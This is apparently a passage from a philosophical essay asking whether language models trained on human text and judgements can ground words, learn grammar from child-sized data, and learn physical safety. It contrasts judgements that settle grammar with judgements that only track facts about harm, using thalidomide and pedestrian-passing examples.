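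A test can also check whether a model connects a word to its surroundings. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), the model has to predict a word such as "book" when the surroundings contain either a book or something else, such as a toy. If it gives "book" a probability of 40% with a book present and 10% with a toy, the matching surroundings reduce the word's surprisal by log₂(0.4/0.1), or 2 bits. In the version of the test that uses pictures, this reduction is evidence that the model connects words with images. The version that uses transcripts of conversations with children describes the surroundings in text, so it shows that a model can connect two kinds of text.

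Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body would be enough to ground a model's words. They imagine a model trained on recordings of everything people see, hear, feel and do, which learns to predict what comes next in each. It would link the word "hot" to the feeling of heat much more richly than a text-trained model could. But it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world, and like a text-trained model it would be trained only to predict. They think a model's internal states refer to things only if the model also has the function of getting those things right. Training on people's ratings might supply this function even without images, because the ratings reward statements that fit the world. This argument is persuasive to the extent that raters know which statements are true.

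Software agents get more direct feedback. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has learned something about "delete" from the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* counts this as a partial answer to the sceptics, but points out that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its weights only if developers train on it later. The agent also risks no injury. Whether such experience improves a model's grasp of words is an open question.

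Pointing shows most clearly how text differs from what it describes. In a driving lesson, the instructor may look at a cyclist and say, "Not that close!" The pupil can see how close the car is. Someone who reads a transcript learns that the car was too close to something, but not what "that close" looks like. A fuller transcript might say that the instructor pointed at a gap of 80 centimetres, but that measurement is useful only to someone who already knows what to do with it. Describing the pointing gives the reader more words in place of the gap that the pupil saw.

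*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, which explains "this" and "that" within language by treating them as referring back to other words, much as "it" does. The theory works for "She bought a bicycle, and that bicycle was stolen," but less well for the driving lesson, where no earlier phrase describes the gap. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares words to indices that people use to look up what they have perceived. If a system has no such perceptions, it misses whatever the words leave out.

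Some example judgements don't have this problem. When a reviewer marks an email as fraud, the model receives the thing being judged, because the email is text. Much of a chatbot's safety training is like this, since it judges requests and responses. In these cases a developer can point to an example by showing text. But the model still doesn't receive the harm the email causes, such as a pensioner losing her savings.

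### What a child hears and what a model reads

A child hears perhaps 100 million words in her first thirteen years, and often fewer. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 times as much.

The comparison matters because of an old argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, that children hear too little evidence to learn some rules of grammar from it alone, and so must start with some knowledge of grammar. For example, to turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences could conclude that one always moves the first "is", and so turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this mistake, although Chomsky thought they seldom hear the longer questions that would rule it out.

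*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that no amount of language could teach a learner grammar without some initial grammatical knowledge. The success of language models is strong evidence against this. The second is that children hear too little language to learn grammar without such knowledge. A model trained on 11 trillion words can't refute this second claim. Gold's theorem doesn't settle it either, for the reasons Johnson gave.

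Researchers can test the second claim by training a network on about as much language as a child hears. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) explains the reasoning. If a network with no bias towards a rule learns it from such text, the rule doesn't need to be innate. If the network fails where children succeed, that is some evidence for an innate bias, but it isn't conclusive because another unbiased learner might do better.

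In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, entrants train models on at most 100 million words, including speech to children and children's books. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the best entries in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words on a standard test of syntax. Collado-Montañez and colleagues report that models in the following round were not far behind LLaMA-2, a much larger model. Presenting simpler material first, as one might with a child, mostly didn't help in the first round.

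These results make it unlikely that learning grammar requires trillions of words, but they don't show that the networks learn as children do. A child has to find the words in a stream of sound, whereas the models receive them already written down. A model can also go through the same text many times. The organisers of the 2025 round limited entrants to ten passes through the text and added a category in which a model could learn by interacting with another model acting as its teacher.

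Children also learn from how people respond to them in conversation. Parents don't often correct grammar explicitly, but they do repeat a child's sentence in a better form, and a child who says "salt" when she means "sugar" usually gets salt. In one respect a language model gets far more correction, because training compares its prediction with the actual next word at every word of the text. People may later rate its responses too. But the training text was not a reply to anything the model wrote, and the raters are usually outside the situation that the response is about.

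The huge quantity of text can compensate for many of a model's disadvantages in learning grammar, since nearly every sentence is an example of how people put words together. Text contains far fewer examples of safety requirements. Few sentences describe a car passing someone on foot, fewer include a judgment of whether it was safe, and hardly any give the distance. People also rarely write about risks that nobody has noticed. A model may therefore have read more than enough text to master English but too few cases to learn how close a car can safely pass.

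### When human standards are unfair

Some of the differences so far may only reflect prejudice in favour of human ways of learning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) accept that the words of AI systems can refer but, as Mandelkern and Linzen report, complain of "crippling anthropocentric biases" in the usual theories of reference. Philosophers built those theories around human speakers, so the theories may well include features of people that reference doesn't need. Mandelkern and Linzen think the usual theories can be applied to models as they stand, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who may use names successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. They suggest most people would accept that Izzy can write about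 Peano. If so, a lack of ordinary experience can't be enough to rule out reference by a model.

A related mistake is to argue that a model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this the redescription fallacy, and compares it with arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. The description may be accurate, but it doesn't show what the parts can do together. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf name two further forms of bias. Testers may overlook an incidental obstacle that hides what a model can do, or dismiss a successful method because people don't use it.

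Critics can fairly be accused of bias when they demand that a model have a body or a childhood without explaining which ability depends on it. A network that adds numbers using waves can still get every sum right. However, assuming that a model is like a person can also make testers too generous, as when they take a correct definition as proof that a model can use a concept. The requirement that a car avoid hitting people concerns what happens to the people, so it would apply equally to a human driver or a network and is not a prejudice about how minds work.

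### What speakers settle and what they can get wrong

If a model overcame all these difficulties and agreed with competent people on every case, there would be little left to ask about its grasp of grammar. English speakers' shared judgements largely determine what counts as good English. If they accept a sentence, and still accept it when they have had time to think, it is hard to see what could make it bad English.

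People can agree that something is safe and be wrong. In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries considered thalidomide safe enough to prescribe to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. A system trained on those doctors' judgements could have matched them perfectly on new patients, but that agreement would have provided no evidence about the drug's effects.

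*Similarity Field Theory* (2025) makes a general claim of this kind about AI systems trained on labels, policies and other traces of what people regard as safe. Such a system can get better at satisfying these criteria without getting closer to what is actually safe, which the paper calls pseudo-alignment. The paper adds that the available descriptions of safety may not determine a single concept. It doesn't estimate how often pseudo-alignment occurs. When those who judge what is safe are well informed, a system that agrees with them more will usually be safer too.

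The paper makes this point only about safety, but philosophers have long drawn the contrast that separates safety from grammar. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Crispin Wright has used this question to distinguish judgements that determine the truth from judgements that only track it. The same distinction can be applied to a model trained on example judgements.

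1. Training on people's judgements teaches a system, at best, to agree with those people in new cases.
2. If the judgements determine the correct answer, a system that agrees with them is right.
3. If the judgements only track the correct answer, a system that agrees with them repeats their mistakes.
4. Competent speakers' judgements largely determine what is grammatical, but nobody's judgement determines whether something will injure people.
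5. So success in learning grammar from judgements is not, by itself, a reason to expect success in learning what is physically safe.

Speakers can also be wrong about grammar, but they can correct themselves by thinking about their own language, without further experiment. Most people reject the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog until they work through it with a pencil. Even on Chomsky's view, where judgements are only evidence of a speaker's competence, the facts about grammar are facts about speakers, whereas the facts about thalidomide were not facts about doctors.

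A better objection is that "safe" is partly up to people. No car is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what counts as harm. People can also define the word however they like for a particular purpose. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave language models acting as safety judges a definition under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most of them applied it to descriptions of sports with more than 95% accuracy, though two models built specially for judging safety did much worse. The definition determines which verdict the judge should give, but it doesn't change how many people get hurt playing football or climbing mountains. Many safety requirements therefore combine a standard that people choose with facts about harm, and the argument applies only to the facts.

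| Requirement | What settles the correct verdict | Can the judges all be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Write acceptable English | How its speakers use it | Hardly, once they have had time to think |
| Drive on the correct side of the road | Law and custom | Not if they include the people who set the rule |
| Do only what you are authorised to do | What the person in charge has permitted | Not if they include that person and the instructions were clear |
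| Keep the risk of injury below an agreed level | People for the level, facts for the risk | Yes, about the risk |
| Do not injure anyone | What happens to people's bodies | Yes |

Conventions and permissions are most like grammar. If an agent is unsure whether it may delete a file, the owner's answer normally settles the question, and examples of what she has allowed before are good training material. But her permission doesn't make the deletion harmless, since the file may hold the only record of a patient's allergies.

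Requirements about physical harm need evidence beyond people's judgments. Asking more people whether 1.2 metres looks like a safe gap gives a better estimate only of what people think. To find out how dangerous the gap is, an engineer could run each recorded pass thousands of times in a simulator, with the small swerves and stumbles that occur on real streets, and count how often the car hits someone. She could then label the pass by comparing that frequency with an agreed limit. If the simulated pedestrians never stumble off the kerb, the labels will be wrong however many reviewers approve them, so she also has to check the simulator against records of real collisions.
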